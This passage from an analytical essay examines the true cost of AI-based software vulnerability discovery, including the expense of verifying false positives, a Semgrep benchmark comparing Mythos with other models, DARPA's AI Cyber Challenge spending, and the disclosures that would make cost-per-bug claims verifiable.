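Checking a model's bug reports can cost far more than the tokens used to produce them. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw, and a model reads 2,000 tokens for each function. At 11 cents per million tokens, reading everything costs $2.20. If the model finds all ten flaws but also flags 5% of the safe functions, someone has to check about 510 reports. At half an hour per report and about $150 an hour, that costs about $38,000, or $3,800 per real flaw.

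AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs software flaws, so it benefits from Fort's conclusion that the system around the model matters more than the model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that Schneier, who cited AISLE's results, is apparently an adviser to the company. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells the model. These interests are a reason to ask everyone for the underlying data. Fort published his full transcripts, so other people could test his claims, and a reader's experiment led him to add the trials on repaired code.

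### A newer test with known answers

In August 2026, Semgrep ran Mythos on four codebases where people had already identified 144 real flaws of one common type. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that 80% of Mythos's findings were correct, but that it found only 20 of the 144 flaws (13.9%). Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, at $22.23 per run.

Anthropic's dashboard can't show how many flaws the scans missed, because nobody knows how many the scanned projects contain. The cost per confirmed bug doesn't account for missed flaws either, so a tool that finds one flaw for $100 and misses 50 has a lower cost per bug than one that finds all 51 for $10,000.

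The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep scored it by a different method from the other models. Changing only the scaffold changed the share of flaws GPT-5.6 Sol found by a factor of 6.5.

Semgrep had no cost figure for Mythos. For GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, it reports $4.29 per run and $0.23 per real flaw. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 19 real flaws, or 13% of 144, but Semgrep lists 16% and ranks GLM 5.2 above Mythos. The percentages may not all be based on the same total. If they aren't, GLM 5.2 found slightly fewer flaws than Mythos.

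The 23 cents also excludes the cost of checking whether each finding is real. Since 82.6% of GLM 5.2's findings were correct, four hours of checking per finding would raise the cost to about $730 per real flaw.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A contest with planted flaws makes costs easier to check. DARPA, a US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real open-source software. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

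The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most written by hand so that no model could have memorised them. They decided what counted as a success and reduced the scores of teams that submitted too many wrong answers, by 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. They also tested each repair against every team's evidence, so a repair that worked only in its author's test would fail. Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

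DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per task and compares it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because the $152 is the cost of one success, according to the slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A success could be a proof that a flaw exists, a repair, a correct verdict on someone else's report, or a correct grouping of these. A team could earn several successes from one flaw, and all seven teams could score on it.

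The slides also give the total spending, $359,000. The teams found 72 different flaws, so the average cost was about $5,000 per flaw, or 33 times the headline figure.

The $152 doesn't seem to fit the $359,000 total, which would have paid for about 2,360 successes at that price. The teams could have had only about 1,800, even if every team had scored on every planted and real flaw and judged all 13 reports correctly. The $82,000 they spent on language models would have paid for about 540, which is more plausible, so DARPA may have left the cost of computing out of the $152.

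Outsiders can check DARPA's figure for the cost of finding a bug only because DARPA published the total, the number of flaws and the definition of a success. DARPA also corrected its count, which at first included 70 planted flaws. No one could check the OpenBSD search the same way.

Even the $5,000 figure doesn't measure the cost of finding flaws in ordinary software. The organisers supplied starting points for testing each program, and the flaws were planted, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones. The total also leaves out two years of development, for which the top three teams alone won $8.5 million in the final. It also covers seven systems searching together, while a buyer would probably run one.

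### What a company would have to publish

Anthropic has a good reason to keep many details secret, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. As a partial solution, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full report. When Anthropic later releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed and that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash. Readers still can't check what the search cost or how many false alarms Anthropic threw away.

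Counts and costs reveal nothing about any particular flaw, and Schneier and Lie called for companies to disclose such totals and allow independent audits. To make a cost per confirmed bug checkable, a company would have to publish:

- every search it ran, including those that found nothing, with the reason for choosing each target;
- the number of runs, the tokens of each kind and the prices it used;
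- the hours that its own staff, outside reviewers and maintainers spent on setup and checking;
- the number of findings before any filtering, how many people reviewed, and how it chose those;
- how many were real, how many were new, and how serious the maintainers considered them;
- results from the same setup on code with known flaws, to show how many it misses.

An auditor who had signed a confidentiality agreement could check the rest. For Anthropic's dashboard, the largest unknown is what share of the candidates that no outside firm has reviewed are real flaws. Checking a random sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about five percentage points. At four hours per candidate and $150 an hour, this would cost $240,000.
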